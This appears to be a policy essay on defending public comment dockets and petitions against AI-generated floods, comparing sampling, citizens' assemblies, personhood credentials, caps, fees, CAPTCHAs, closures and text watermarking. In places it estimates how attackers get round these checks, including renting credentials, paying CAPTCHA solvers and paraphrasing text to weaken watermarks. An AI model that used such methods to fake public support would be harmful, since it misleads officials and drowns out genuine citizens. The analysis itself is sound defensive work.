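Machine reading can extract arguments from a pile of letters, but it can't show whether the people named on them agreed to send them. Officials don't have to ask everyone to find out. The number of replies they need is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / e)²

where p is the share of senders who agreed and e is the acceptable margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5. For a margin of five percentage points, n comes to 385. The size of the docket makes almost no difference, since 20,000 letters require 378 replies and 20 million require 385. An attacker who sends a thousand times as many letters barely adds to the officials' work.

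The difficulty is getting replies. In Southern California, five of the 172 people contacted answered. At that rate, getting 385 replies would mean contacting more than 13,000 people, and those who answered might still differ from those who didn't.

A smaller sample works better if officials try hard to reach everyone in it. Suppose they pick 200 letters at random and reach 160 of the people named by email, phone and post. Of these, 120 confirm their letters and 40 deny them. The other 40 letters could all be genuine or all be forged, so between 20% and 40% of the sample is forged. Allowing for chance in the choice of letters widens the range to roughly 14% to 47%. That range is still wide, but it rules out both a docket with no forgeries and one that is nearly all fake. At half an hour of staff time for each letter, the check would cost about $3,000.

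A first check can be even smaller. If 10% of the letters are forgeries, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Officials who find one can then sample separately from each company or campaign that delivered letters, because forgeries tend to come from particular contractors. This is also fairer, since one dishonest firm won't cast doubt on everyone else's supporters.

Sampling shows how many letters are forged without identifying each forgery, so officials who learn that a quarter are forged can lower the total but can't remove the forged letters. Regulations.gov also accepts anonymous comments, and nobody can contact those writers to check. Some people may feel intimidated if the government calls to ask whether they really criticised it, so it would be better for the call to come from an independent body, such as an inspector general, than from the agency whose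 rule they opposed.

### Inviting citizens at random

An institution that wants to know what the public thinks can choose whom to ask. Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random, balance the group by characteristics such as age, sex and region, and pay members to spend several weekends hearing evidence and agreeing on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample, bring the participants together for discussion with experts, and survey them again.

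Flooding doesn't help here, because sending 10,000 messages doesn't make anyone more likely to be invited. Invented people can't be invited if the invitations go to real addresses.

Both methods have influenced policy. Ireland's 99-member Citizens' Assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In the 1990s, Texas electricity companies used deliberative polls to consult their customers. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half before the discussions to more than four-fifths afterwards, and the companies later invested in wind power.

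They are expensive, though. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or roughly £4,800 each. A council could not spend that on every planning dispute. An ordinary opinion poll costs much less and is just as hard to flood, but it records what people think before they have heard much about the subject.

The members of a randomly drawn assembly are also partly self-selected. Organisers of the British assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and only about 6% produced a volunteer. Balancing the group by age or region can't correct for other differences between volunteers and everyone else. An attacker would have to target the recruiters, the choice of experts or the members themselves. In 2018 Ireland's assembly dropped seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of approaching strangers. The organisers could fix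 this quickly because they knew who the members were and who had recruited them.

Even a fair random draw leaves a legitimacy problem. Someone whose home lies in the path of a new road will not be satisfied that 100 strangers considered it. Random selection also tends to miss rare knowledge, since the one landlord who knows about the wiring will almost certainly not be among the 100. It can therefore replace a petition or a sign-in list as a measure of opinion, but not a comment docket as a source of facts. US agencies would have to keep taking comments anyway, and in 2021 the Administrative Conference suggested alternative methods only as a supplement.

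### Should officials ignore the numbers?

Officials could defend against inflated totals by counting each argument once, however many people make it. Entering 999,999 in a form field or signing up 50,000 invented opponents would then achieve nothing. US law already leans toward this approach, and Marcum and Paine point out that a high total can obscure the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

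But the number of people who raise an issue can be a relevant fact. Suppose an agency proposes to close rural benefit offices, and one person writes that she would have to drive two hours to the next one. If 4,000 people from 300 counties say the same, the agency learns that the problem is widespread, which affects whether the rule's costs outweigh its benefits. An agency that records "travel time" as a single argument loses this information. This mostly hurts people who can describe their own lives but can't afford a lawyer to find a new legal objection.

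A language model can produce hundreds of different arguments against a rule as easily as hundreds of versions of one. An agency must answer only the significant ones, but someone has to decide which those are, and a plausible argument with an invented citation takes time to dismiss. Counting arguments therefore protects against fake crowds better than against a well-funded opponent who wants delay.

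It makes more sense to look for arguments and measure public support separately. Officials can search the docket for arguments and facts, and estimate how many people share a concern from a random survey or from a sample of comments whose senders they have checked. If they publish the number of comments received, they can also publish the estimated share that is genuine.

Federal agencies may get new advice on handling comments. On October 26, 2026, the Administrative Conference asked for views on how agencies collect, share and answer them. The deadline is December 28, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The request is part of a larger project, and Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) lists the use of contractors and AI tools to receive, analyse and answer comments within its scope. Consultants will share a fee of at most $25,000. The Conference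 expects to consider recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will wait at least another year for them.

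## What would proof of personhood achieve?

Officials can estimate by sampling how many letters are forged, but only after the letters arrive. Proof of personhood would keep duplicates out before they arrive. It is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has only one account, ideally without revealing who that person is. A petition site that could check this would accept one signature from each person and refuse the rest.

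Douceur's 2002 paper on Sybil attacks explains why it is hard to establish that two signers of an online petition are different people. Like the computers in the networks he studied, a petition site has no information about strangers except the messages they send. Its operators can test the signers themselves, ask members they already trust, or rely on an authority that has checked them. Douceur proved that the first two methods fail under realistic conditions.

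If the test is a puzzle that takes computing power to solve, it has to be easy enough for an old phone. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can then pass as 1,000 people. The attacker is limited to 1,000 only if everyone has to solve their puzzle at the same moment. A petition stays open for weeks or months, so the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and sign many more times.

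Vouching fails in a similar way. If a newcomer needs the support of five members, five dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. Unless honest members all check newcomers at the same time, an attacker can also show a different identity to each group of five, so 1,000 honest members could admit 200 versions of one person.

The remaining option is an authority that issues identities. Some systems rely on one implicitly, such as a site that counts internet addresses and so depends on the organisations that hand them out. But an authority solves the problem only if it gives each person exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method of ensuring this.

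### How a personhood credential works

The best-known proposal is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). It argues that AI systems can write like people, generate faces and solve CAPTCHAs, but can't turn up at an office in person or break modern cryptography. A credential that people obtain offline and use through cryptography would therefore be very hard for a machine to fake. The paper also warns that without such credentials, institutions overwhelmed by fakes may demand full identification for everything. Two of the three lead authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest scheme of this kind. The paper says it does not endorse any particular scheme.

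In one of its examples, a state issues a credential to everyone with a tax number. When Ann applies, the state checks that nobody has already used her tax number. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a public key and a secret key that never leaves the phone. The state adds the public key to a list of valid keys and marks Ann's tax number as used.

When Ann signs a petition, her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list. The proof shows that this is true without revealing anything else, so the site can tell that a credential holder is signing but not which one.

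Her phone also sends a code, which Adler and colleagues call a nullifier:

code = f(secret key, name of the petition)

The function f scrambles its inputs so that nobody can work back from the code to the key. The proof covers this calculation too, so Ann can't make up a code. The same key and petition always give the same code, so if Ann signs again, the code matches her earlier one and the site rejects the signature. On another petition her phone produces a different code, and nobody, including the state, can tell that both codes came from her.

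The system is weakest when Ann loses her phone. If the state gives her a new credential without cancelling the old one, she may have two. To cancel the old one, the state has to know which key was hers, so it must keep a record that a more private system would not hold. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial answer, because a lost or stolen credential then soon stops working even if nobody cancels it.

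They also want several competing issuers, since a sole issuer could shut people out or abuse their data. But if a petition accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to sign three times.

### Government identity, iris scans and vouching

Governments already keep the kind of register an issuer needs. Every EU member state must offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, containing identity data that is unique to its holder within that country. But according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), the wallets lack the feature petitions need most, a limit of one lasting pseudonym per person on each site. A wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each website, much like Ann's code, but the current design lets a user hold several at one site and delete them, so someone could sign a petition, delete the pseudonym and sign again.

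A site could prevent this by asking for identifying data, but the signature would no longer be anonymous. The European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition scheme, asks signatories for personal details that national authorities can check.

Porcelli proposes an intermediary between the wallet and the websites that would check each person's wallet and sign a batch of digital tokens without seeing them. A website would accept each token once. The website couldn't identify the person, and the intermediary couldn't tell where the tokens went. But someone with 50 tokens could sign a petition 50 times. Porcelli concedes that comments and votes need one fixed pseudonym per person on each site, which no wallet yet provides.

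World ID checks a person's body instead of a document. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World and the Orb had scanned more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. The Orb total was 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A petition site that accepted levels below an Orb scan would have a much weaker limit on repeat signatures.

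World has attracted many members by giving them its own cryptocurrency, and regulators have objected to this. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that the payments had induced people to consent. The Philippines' privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October for a similar reason. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered the scanning to stop in 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists these cases and others in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. Paying people to enrol also creates a practical problem, because someone who joined for money may lend the credential for money.

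In vouching schemes, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. This requires no government or biometric scanner, but members can more easily confirm that someone exists than that she has no other account. Adler and colleagues note that a person with separate circles of friends may be able to get a credential from each. These schemes have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, in which members vouch for applicants who submit a video, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

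Idena, another scheme, addressed Douceur's timing problem by having all its members take a test at the same moment, so one person couldn't take it twice. It still failed because, according to research that Porcelli cites, operators known as puppeteers gained control of other members' accounts, at best by paying them for access. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Each account may well have had a real person behind it, but many of those people were no longer making the decisions.

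All these methods depend on an honest issuer. A dishonest one could create thousands of credentials for people who don't exist, and every site that accepted the issuer's credentials would let the fakes in. This is a particular concern if a government issues the credentials and also wants its own proposal to look popular.

### What would 20,000 credentials cost?

If a docket accepts only one comment per credential, a flood of 20,000 comments needs 20,000 credentials, and at a market price of p each, the attacker pays 20,000 × p. Reliable prices for personhood credentials are not available, so the table uses prices for comparable favours.

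| Price per credential (p) | Cost of 20,000 | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $0.49 | $9,800 | What the broadband industry paid for each supposed supporter in 2017 |
| $5 | $100,000 | Payments for paper signatures filmed in San Francisco |
| $25 | $500,000 | Median for tasks on a site where AI agents hire people |

The last price comes from a study by Mehta, which Porcelli cites. The tasks on that site included credential fraud and getting past login checks, but the median is not the price of renting a credential.

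AI can write the same 20,000 letters for about $200, so credentials would be almost all of the cost. At $25 per credential, the $4.2 million that the broadband industry spent in 2017 would have bought 168,000 comments instead of 8.5 million. The student who sent 7.7 million would have needed more than $190 million. Credentials would stop hobbyists and make the largest floods impractical, but a company with a great deal at stake could still afford 20,000 letters.

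The real price may be low. Adler and colleagues argue that people will be reluctant to part with their only credential, which should keep the price up. This is convincing for an outright sale but not for a loan. Ann's code for one docket is useless anywhere else, so if she submits somebody else's comment, she gives up only the chance to submit her own. Most people never comment on any docket, so a few dollars for a few minutes' work might be enough to persuade them.

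An attacker who buys credentials outright can also use them more than once:

cost per flood = 20,000 × p / m

where m is the number of dockets the attacker floods before the credentials expire. At $25 each and ten dockets, a flood costs $50,000. Ann's privacy helps the attacker here, because nobody can see that the same 20,000 credentials appeared on all ten dockets. Shorter expiry dates would reduce m, but honest holders would have to renew more often.

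Buying credentials carries a risk that copying names from a database doesn't, because any seller could reveal the scheme. If each of 20,000 sellers has a one in 10,000 chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. A middleman can reduce the damage by not telling sellers who the customer is. Because no technical defense is foolproof, Schroeder and colleagues think the realistic aim is to raise attackers' costs and their risk of discovery.

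Cryptographers have proposed credentials that would discourage renting. One type reveals its owner's identity after too many uses in the same place. With another, a seller who helps a buyer risks the buyer stealing the secret behind the credential. According to Porcelli, neither is a standard yet. Neither would deter Ann from keeping her phone and submitting the buyer's text herself, once.

Thieves can also steal credentials by infecting phones with malware. The owner may not notice until she tries to comment and the site tells her that she already has.

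### Which floods would credentials stop?

Credentials would help most by making comment counts more trustworthy. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of a flood left the official only 62% sure that the public opposed the rule. If credentials cut that chance to 5%, many hostile comments would be about 5.6 times as likely if the public opposed the rule as if it didn't, and the official would be 85% sure of public opposition. Adler and colleagues add that credentials would make it harder to dismiss a genuine result by blaming bots. Large movements would benefit most because such doubts hurt them most.

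A credential shows that a signer is a distinct person, but not that the name on the entry is theirs. An impostor with a credential could still have signed in as Senator Victoria Hunt on Washington's sign-in list, but only once, and only by giving up their own entry. Entering a name 50 or 100 times, as happened on that list, would have taken 50 or 100 credentials.

Proof of personhood would also make common knowledge easier to restore. If each entry on the neighbours' list had required a credential, nobody could have added the 9,000 invented names that kept the 1,000 neighbours at home without paying for 9,000 credentials. But people far away can hold credentials too, so the neighbours would also need proof that everyone on the list lived nearby. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could combine a personhood credential with others that confirm facts such as where they live.

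Proof of personhood would make it more expensive to bury genuine messages under fakes. In the earlier example, 20,000 fakes cut the chance that an office would open a given genuine message from 50% to 1.2%. If credentials limited the attacker to 1,000 fakes, the chance would be about 17%.

On social media, the benefit depends on whether the attacker needs many fake accounts. The 25,860 fake accounts that flooded Russian hashtags in 2011 would have cost nearly $650,000 at $25 each. But the Syrian botnet tweeted around the clock from only 130 accounts, which would have cost $3,250. Limiting the number of accounts does little against such a botnet unless the platform also limits how much each account can post. Credentials would not have stopped the officials who wrote posts for the Chinese government or the Iranians who insulted protesters under their own names, since these were real people.

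Credentials would help least with exhaustion, because a person with one valid credential can still file thousands of pages, and so can an AI agent acting for them. Neither Adler and colleagues' credential nor Porcelli's tokens would let a site tell whether a message came from the holder or from the holder's software.

Proof of personhood might even hide one kind of overuse. When the British service sends a resident's objection to every housing project under review, planners can see the same name on each one. If planners saw only a code that changed with each project, they could not tell that one person had objected to all of them.

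An organisation that mobilises 100,000 willing people would pass every check, as it should. Credentials would protect it from suspicion that it had invented its supporters. But a company that secretly paid for the same campaign would also pass, because a credential doesn't show who organised or paid for a message.

### Exclusion and surveillance

Any compulsory credential shuts out the people who can't get one. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document. The EU wallet requires a suitable personal device, and Porcelli points out that it leaves out people who live outside the EU. World had about 1.1 million members in North America in April 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman's World expanded its human verification platform* (2026). That is well under 1% of the population, so a US docket that required World ID would exclude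 nearly all potential commenters. World planned to put most residents of San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within ten minutes of an Orb, but that would not help people in rural areas.

Schmitz and colleagues still recommend building digital identity into the government services most exposed to floods. This is reasonable for benefits and tax returns, where officials must identify the applicant anyway, but much harder to justify for a comment docket, where they don't need to know who is writing.

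The mathematics behind Ann's code stops people from linking her signatures through her credential, but a site can still record her internet address, and her writing may reveal who she is. If she enrols and comments a few minutes later, the issuer and the site could compare times and guess her identity. A government that issues credentials also knows who has one, even if it can't see where they use it. Porcelli notes that it could cut off a critic by revoking the identity data behind their tokens, and Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents.

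Cancelling a credential can reveal something about its holder. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) gives the example of a driving licence, where a revoked status may suggest a conviction for drunk driving. Similarly, if an issuer cancelled a personhood credential along with a visa, the credential's status could suggest that the holder had lost the visa.

People can also feel pressure to join schemes that are officially voluntary. Torpey reports that World now offers to place Orbs in offices so that companies can verify staff on video calls. Employees can refuse, but they may not feel comfortable doing so. Biometric Update has also reported a digital rights activist's complaint that World's success in Latin America rests on dubious grounds.

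People may keep quiet even if the system works perfectly. Few can check the cryptography, so someone who wants to report her employer's pollution has to decide whether to trust it. Adler and colleagues accept that people need to feel anonymous as well as be anonymous. If they stay silent, a docket could lose some of its most useful comments, since people with inside knowledge often risk the most by speaking up.

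### Can a US agency ask who you are?

US agencies generally do not check commenters' identities. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify who they are. Some comment forms require a name, but anyone can type a false one.

The law is unsettled on whether an agency could make commenters have a credential. The Act requires agencies to give "interested persons" an opportunity to take part, and a commenter turned away for lack of a credential could argue that the agency denied her that opportunity. The agency would also have trouble defending the rejection if the comment raised a serious objection, since a flaw in a rule matters regardless of who points it out.

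The First Amendment raises a second difficulty. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that Washington State could generally publish the names on referendum petitions, partly because of the state's interest in preventing fraud. A state therefore has a better reason to identify people who sign a petition that can force a public vote than people who submit comments. Courts might accept a personhood credential more readily because it reveals much less than a name, but no court appears to have decided the question.

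Legislatures and city councils have more freedom because they have no duty to answer everyone who writes. Washington's legislature could probably require a credential for its sign-in list and still let people without one write to the committee.

Adler and colleagues want governments to promote credentials in public comment processes, which would also help people get used to them. A federal agency would run the least legal risk by making the credential optional and publishing two totals, one for comments with a credential and one for those without. The official in the earlier example could then rely on the first total and still read every comment for its arguments. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the danger that people will discount anything without a credential. In the credential's first years, that would include most of the genuine comments on almost any US docket.

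## What do rate limits, fees and closures achieve?

Even a site that can't check who its visitors are can limit how much each account sends, or require money, time or computing power for each message. At 50 cents a comment, a citizen who comments once would pay 50 cents, while someone who sends 20,000 comments would pay $10,000. Such a requirement works if citizens hardly notice it but it stops attackers, which depends on how much more a flood is worth to an attacker than one comment is to a citizen.

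### Caps on each account

If a site allows L messages per account and an attacker holds S accounts, then

largest possible flood = L × S

A cap on comments per account works only as well as the check on who may open an account. With a cap of two, an attacker who has 10,000 email addresses can still send 20,000 comments. Lowering the cap to one would force the attacker to open another 10,000 addresses to send as many, which software can do. If each account required a $25 personhood credential, those extra accounts would cost the attacker $250,000.

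Caps work better against attackers with few accounts. A limit of 50 tweets a day would have held the Syrian network's 64 core bots to 3,200 instead of about 52,000, and few ordinary users would have noticed it. The same limit would have done nothing in Russia, where 25,860 accounts sent an average of 17 tweets each over two days.

A site without accounts can apply its limits to internet addresses instead. Japanese officials blocked submissions from some addresses during the energy consultation, a step that takes almost no preparation. But everyone in an office, a university or a library may share one address, so a block can shut out people who have sent nothing. A block also fails against attackers who change addresses, as Weiss did in his Idaho test.

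Limiting the number of submissions does not make them shorter. Of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, 34 involved longer or more complex submissions without any rise in their number. Institutions can also cap length, as US federal appeals courts do by limiting a main brief to 13,000 words. But a strict word limit on public comments would cut off engineering studies and medical data, which are often what an agency most needs. A less strict option is to ask for a one-page summary with each long submission, but someone still has to check the other pages for serious objections.

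### arXiv's two-paper limit

A cap that arXiv introduced in October 2026 is a useful test. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

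Nobody may now submit more than two papers in a calendar month. According to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, rejected papers count towards the two, but papers that a co-author submits do not. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit. A group of ten could submit 20 papers a month.

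arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 5% a month since March, when they first passed 30,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. So the cap made no obvious difference to the total, although one month is a short trial.

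The cap could hardly have reduced total submissions much if most of the growth came from people who submit one or two papers. If arXiv applied the cap to everyone, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers in October. Few of them can be fake, because arXiv has tightened its check on accounts. New authors have needed an endorsement from an established author since January, according to Gault (2026), whereas an academic email address used to be enough. S in the formula is therefore large because there are many scientists.

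arXiv also had a narrower aim than reducing the total. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. A cap can fix that even while submissions rise. The number of support tickets and the length of the delays would be better measures of its success than the monthly total.

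The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based its limit on how much its volunteers can read, when scientists with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from one result to the next in days. She is right about the basis, and the limit will hold back some productive people. But arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its moderation, and without a limit the volunteers would still be short of time and would spend most of it on the most prolific authors. The objection is weaker for a comment docket, since hardly any citizen needs to send three comments on one rule.

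### Making computers pay

The idea of making senders use computing power comes from research on junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard problem before the recipient accepts the message. They suggested, among other problems, extracting square roots modulo a prime number. In a toy version, the sender's computer must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Finding the answer, 5, takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication, since 5 × 5 = 25 = 23 + 2. With primes hundreds of digits long, the sender's computer has to do over a thousand times as much work as the recipient's.

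Laurie and Clayton (2004) pointed out that the case for requiring computing work for each email has to be tested against how much email honest people send. The requirement seems ideal because it would limit spammers, who send in bulk and have only so much processing time, but hardly affect ordinary people, whose computers are idle most of the time.

*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work*, by Laurie and Clayton, considers two puzzles. One takes about 50 seconds per email, which limits a computer running day and night to 1,750 emails a day. The other takes nearly six minutes, which limits it to 250. Only 1.56% of the legitimate machines in their data sent more than 250 emails a day. But ordinary people's machines don't work around the clock as spammers' do, and measured by the hour, 13% of the legitimate machines sent mail faster than the harder puzzle would have allowed. Some of these were mailing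 lists, which could be exempted, but many were not.

Even at that price, some spammers earned enough per sale to buy the computers they needed. Others used hijacked computers, whose owners paid for the electricity. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to public comments, because an honest commenter sends one message, not 250. A puzzle that takes a computer ten seconds to solve would bother hardly anyone. But solving it for 20,000 comments would take only about 56 processor-hours, which a laptop with eight processor cores could finish in seven hours. At five cents per processor-hour, renting the processors would cost less than $3.

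Making the puzzle harder doesn't help much. If it takes an hour on the attacker's processors, the attacker pays $1,000, or five cents a comment, about a tenth of what the broadband industry paid for each supposed supporter in 2017. Someone with a phone a tenth as fast has to leave it running for ten hours. A small charge can ruin a spammer, who needs a profit on messages that nearly everyone ignores, but a company that could lose millions under a new rule can pay far more per message.

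One proposed fix for email spam was to combine puzzles with reputation. According to CircleID, the researchers Camp and Liu noted that a computer that suddenly starts sending mail has a better than 95% chance of being a source of spam, so the system would track senders and treat newcomers more strictly. On a docket, this would wrongly favour trade associations, which comment often and would build good reputations, over citizens, most of whom are writing to an agency for the first time.

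### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA instead requires human attention from the sender, by setting a task that software is assumed to be unable to do, but this assumption has mostly failed. Schmitz and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper, write that these tests no longer reliably identify human visitors. Attackers can also hire people to solve them for 0.1 to 0.3 cents each, or $20 to $60 for 20,000 comments.

The test probably burdens an honest commenter more than an attacker. Someone who spends 20 seconds on it and values her time at $20 an hour loses about 11 cents' worth of time, at least 37 times what the attacker pays. People with poor eyesight may be unable to pass it.

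CAPTCHAs still stop people who write a simple script and don't want to spend money or effort on getting past them. The 19-year-old student who sent 7.7 million net neutrality comments in 2017 would have had to pay roughly $7,700 to $23,000 for people to solve a CAPTCHA for each one, if prices were similar then. That might well have been too much for the student, but it would have been less than 1% of the industry's $4.2 million budget.

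### Fees, and who gives up

Money is harder to fake than attention or computing power. The table compares the cost of submitting 20,000 comments under different charges, assuming five cents an hour for processors and $20 an hour for people's time.

| Charge per comment | Attacker's bill for 20,000 | What an honest commenter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second puzzle | under $3 | ten seconds, or longer on an old phone |
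| CAPTCHA | $20 to $60 | about 20 seconds, if she can solve it |
| $1 fee | $20,000 | $1, and a way to pay online |
| One-hour visit to an office | $400,000 | an hour, plus the journey |

Only the last two would hinder a company, and those two would also keep many citizens away. A $1 fee, like a credential, would make floods of millions of messages impractical. But a business that wants 20,000 letters on a local air-quality rule could easily pay $20,000, while some of the rule's supporters would not bother to enter their card details.

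A fee helps if it deters a larger share of the fake letters than of the genuine ones. Take the office from the earlier example, which can read 250 letters and receives 500 genuine ones and 20,000 fakes. If it picks letters at random, it reads about six genuine ones. Suppose a $5 fee discourages half the genuine writers, and the attacker has $50,000, so can send only 10,000 fakes. The office now picks its 250 letters from 250 genuine ones and 10,000 fakes. It receives half as many letters but still reads only about six genuine ones, all from people who could spare $5.

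Schmitz and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such obstacles mostly deter people who are poorer, less at ease with computers or otherwise vulnerable. An hour's visit to a government office is easy for a lobbyist who works nearby and very hard for a nurse on shifts or someone who looks after a disabled parent. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), a blog post about AI-driven floods, notes that making it expensive to be a fake person also makes it "somewhat expensive to be a person". In many places it is illegal to charge for welfare applications, partly because fees would deter vulnerable people.

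Governments may choose fees anyway, because they are quick to introduce wherever a payment system already exists. In 14 of the 84 surges (17%), officials responded by adding some kind of obstacle. Schmitz and colleagues cite the return of fees for freedom-of-information requests in Australia as a response that appears to have worked. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say only that Australia has considered those fees in response to a wave of AI-generated requests, and a fee that is only being considered can't have reduced requests yet. They have better evidence from older surges, in which fees and caps reduced demand.

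A fee is also a crude identity check, since 20,000 payments from one bank card are easy to spot. The check would deter some forgers but end anonymity for honest critics. A US agency that charged a fee would face the same legal objections as one that required a credential.

Defenders can sometimes remove an attacker's reward without charging ordinary users. In the Netherlands, firms were filing objections to property tax valuations on homeowners' behalf, and a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request. In January 2026, the software project curl, which makes a widely used tool for moving data across the internet, suspended its payments for reports of security flaws after what it called an "explosion in AI slop reports". Neither measure fits a comment docket directly, because nobody earns a fee for an individual comment. The closest equivalent is for officials to stop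 quoting raw comment totals.

### Closing the channel

When everything else seems too slow, an institution can stop accepting messages. This ends the backlog at once, but it may achieve what the attacker wants. In the flooded office, a genuine letter still had a 1.2% chance of being read, and closing the inbox reduces that to zero. Similarly, an opponent who floods a petition with false signatures to stop people from signing it succeeds if the petition is closed.

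Closing a consultation also encourages more floods. If 20,000 letters, written by AI for $200 in total, can shut one consultation, someone will try it on the next. Officials who dislike public criticism may welcome the excuse to end a consultation. A US agency that closed a docket early would also give the rule's opponents an argument to use in court.

The best argument for closures is that a short one can save a channel that would otherwise fail for good. The magazine *Clarkesworld* reopened submissions once its editors could screen out machine-written stories. SocArXiv, an archive for social science papers, also used a closure well. According to its director (Cohen, 2026), it turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give a committee time to write an AI policy. The archive stayed open for other subjects, accepted some empirical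 studies of AI in society case by case, and published the policy in March.

Both closures gave the staff time to build a better system before reopening. Without one, the flood resumes. *Clarkesworld*'s fix may not last, and Schneier and Sanders argue on Schneier on Security that magazines that want only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. That would permanently shut out unknown writers, whom open submissions are meant to find.

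The writers and scientists could also wait without losing much, whereas a comment that arrives after the vote is useless. If an agency has to close its docket for ten days, it should extend the deadline by at least ten days. The extension protects commenters but delays the rule, which may be all the attacker wanted.

It is usually better to close only the part that attackers are abusing. When outsiders showed that anyone could inflate the counter on regulations.gov, the site's operators removed the faulty question and kept accepting comments. Officials facing a flood of letters can keep the inbox open, stop publishing the running total, and sort the letters later. But if a platform shuts down a protest hashtag, people who plan to march on Saturday can't wait for it to reopen on Monday.

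## What do provenance, disclosure and penalties achieve?

Caps, fees and closures affect honest and dishonest senders alike, because an institution usually can't tell them apart. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a message came from, could help it do so. Content provenance shows how a text or picture was made, including whether AI produced it. Sender provenance shows who sent a message, on whose behalf, and who paid. Recent AI laws deal mostly with content provenance, although sender provenance would do more against the floods that have happened so far.

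### Marks on files and text

The main standard for recording where files come from is that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a short, cryptographically signed record to each file, stating, for example, that an AI model generated the image. The signature covers a fingerprint of the file, so an altered picture no longer matches its record. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built the standard into some cameras. OpenAI attaches such records to the images ChatGPT makes, but a screenshot of one of these images carries no record.

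California has turned this approach into law. The state's AI Transparency Act applies to developers whose AI systems have over a million monthly users, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public comment. These developers must embed hidden marks in what their systems generate and offer the public a free tool for detecting them. The tool has to handle audio, images and video, but it doesn't have to handle text. It could therefore help an official check a photo of a flooded field or a video of a witness, but not a typed comment.

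Text needs a mark in the words themselves. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software acts each time the model is about to choose its next token. It uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

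z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. Human text should be about half green, and z measures how far a text is above that, in standard deviations.

Suppose the nudge makes 70% of tokens green. A 300-word letter of 400 tokens then has 280 green ones, which gives a z of 8, a score that would almost never occur by chance. A 30-word comment of 40 tokens has 28 green ones, which gives a z of 2.5. Just under 1% of human comments of that length would score at least that high, so flagging comments at that score would produce about 80 false accusations in a docket with 10,000 of them.

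Rewording weakens the mark in long letters too. If another program rewrites the 400-token letter and only a quarter of the original word choices survive, the expected count falls to 220 and z falls to 2, a score that about one human-written letter in 40 would reach.

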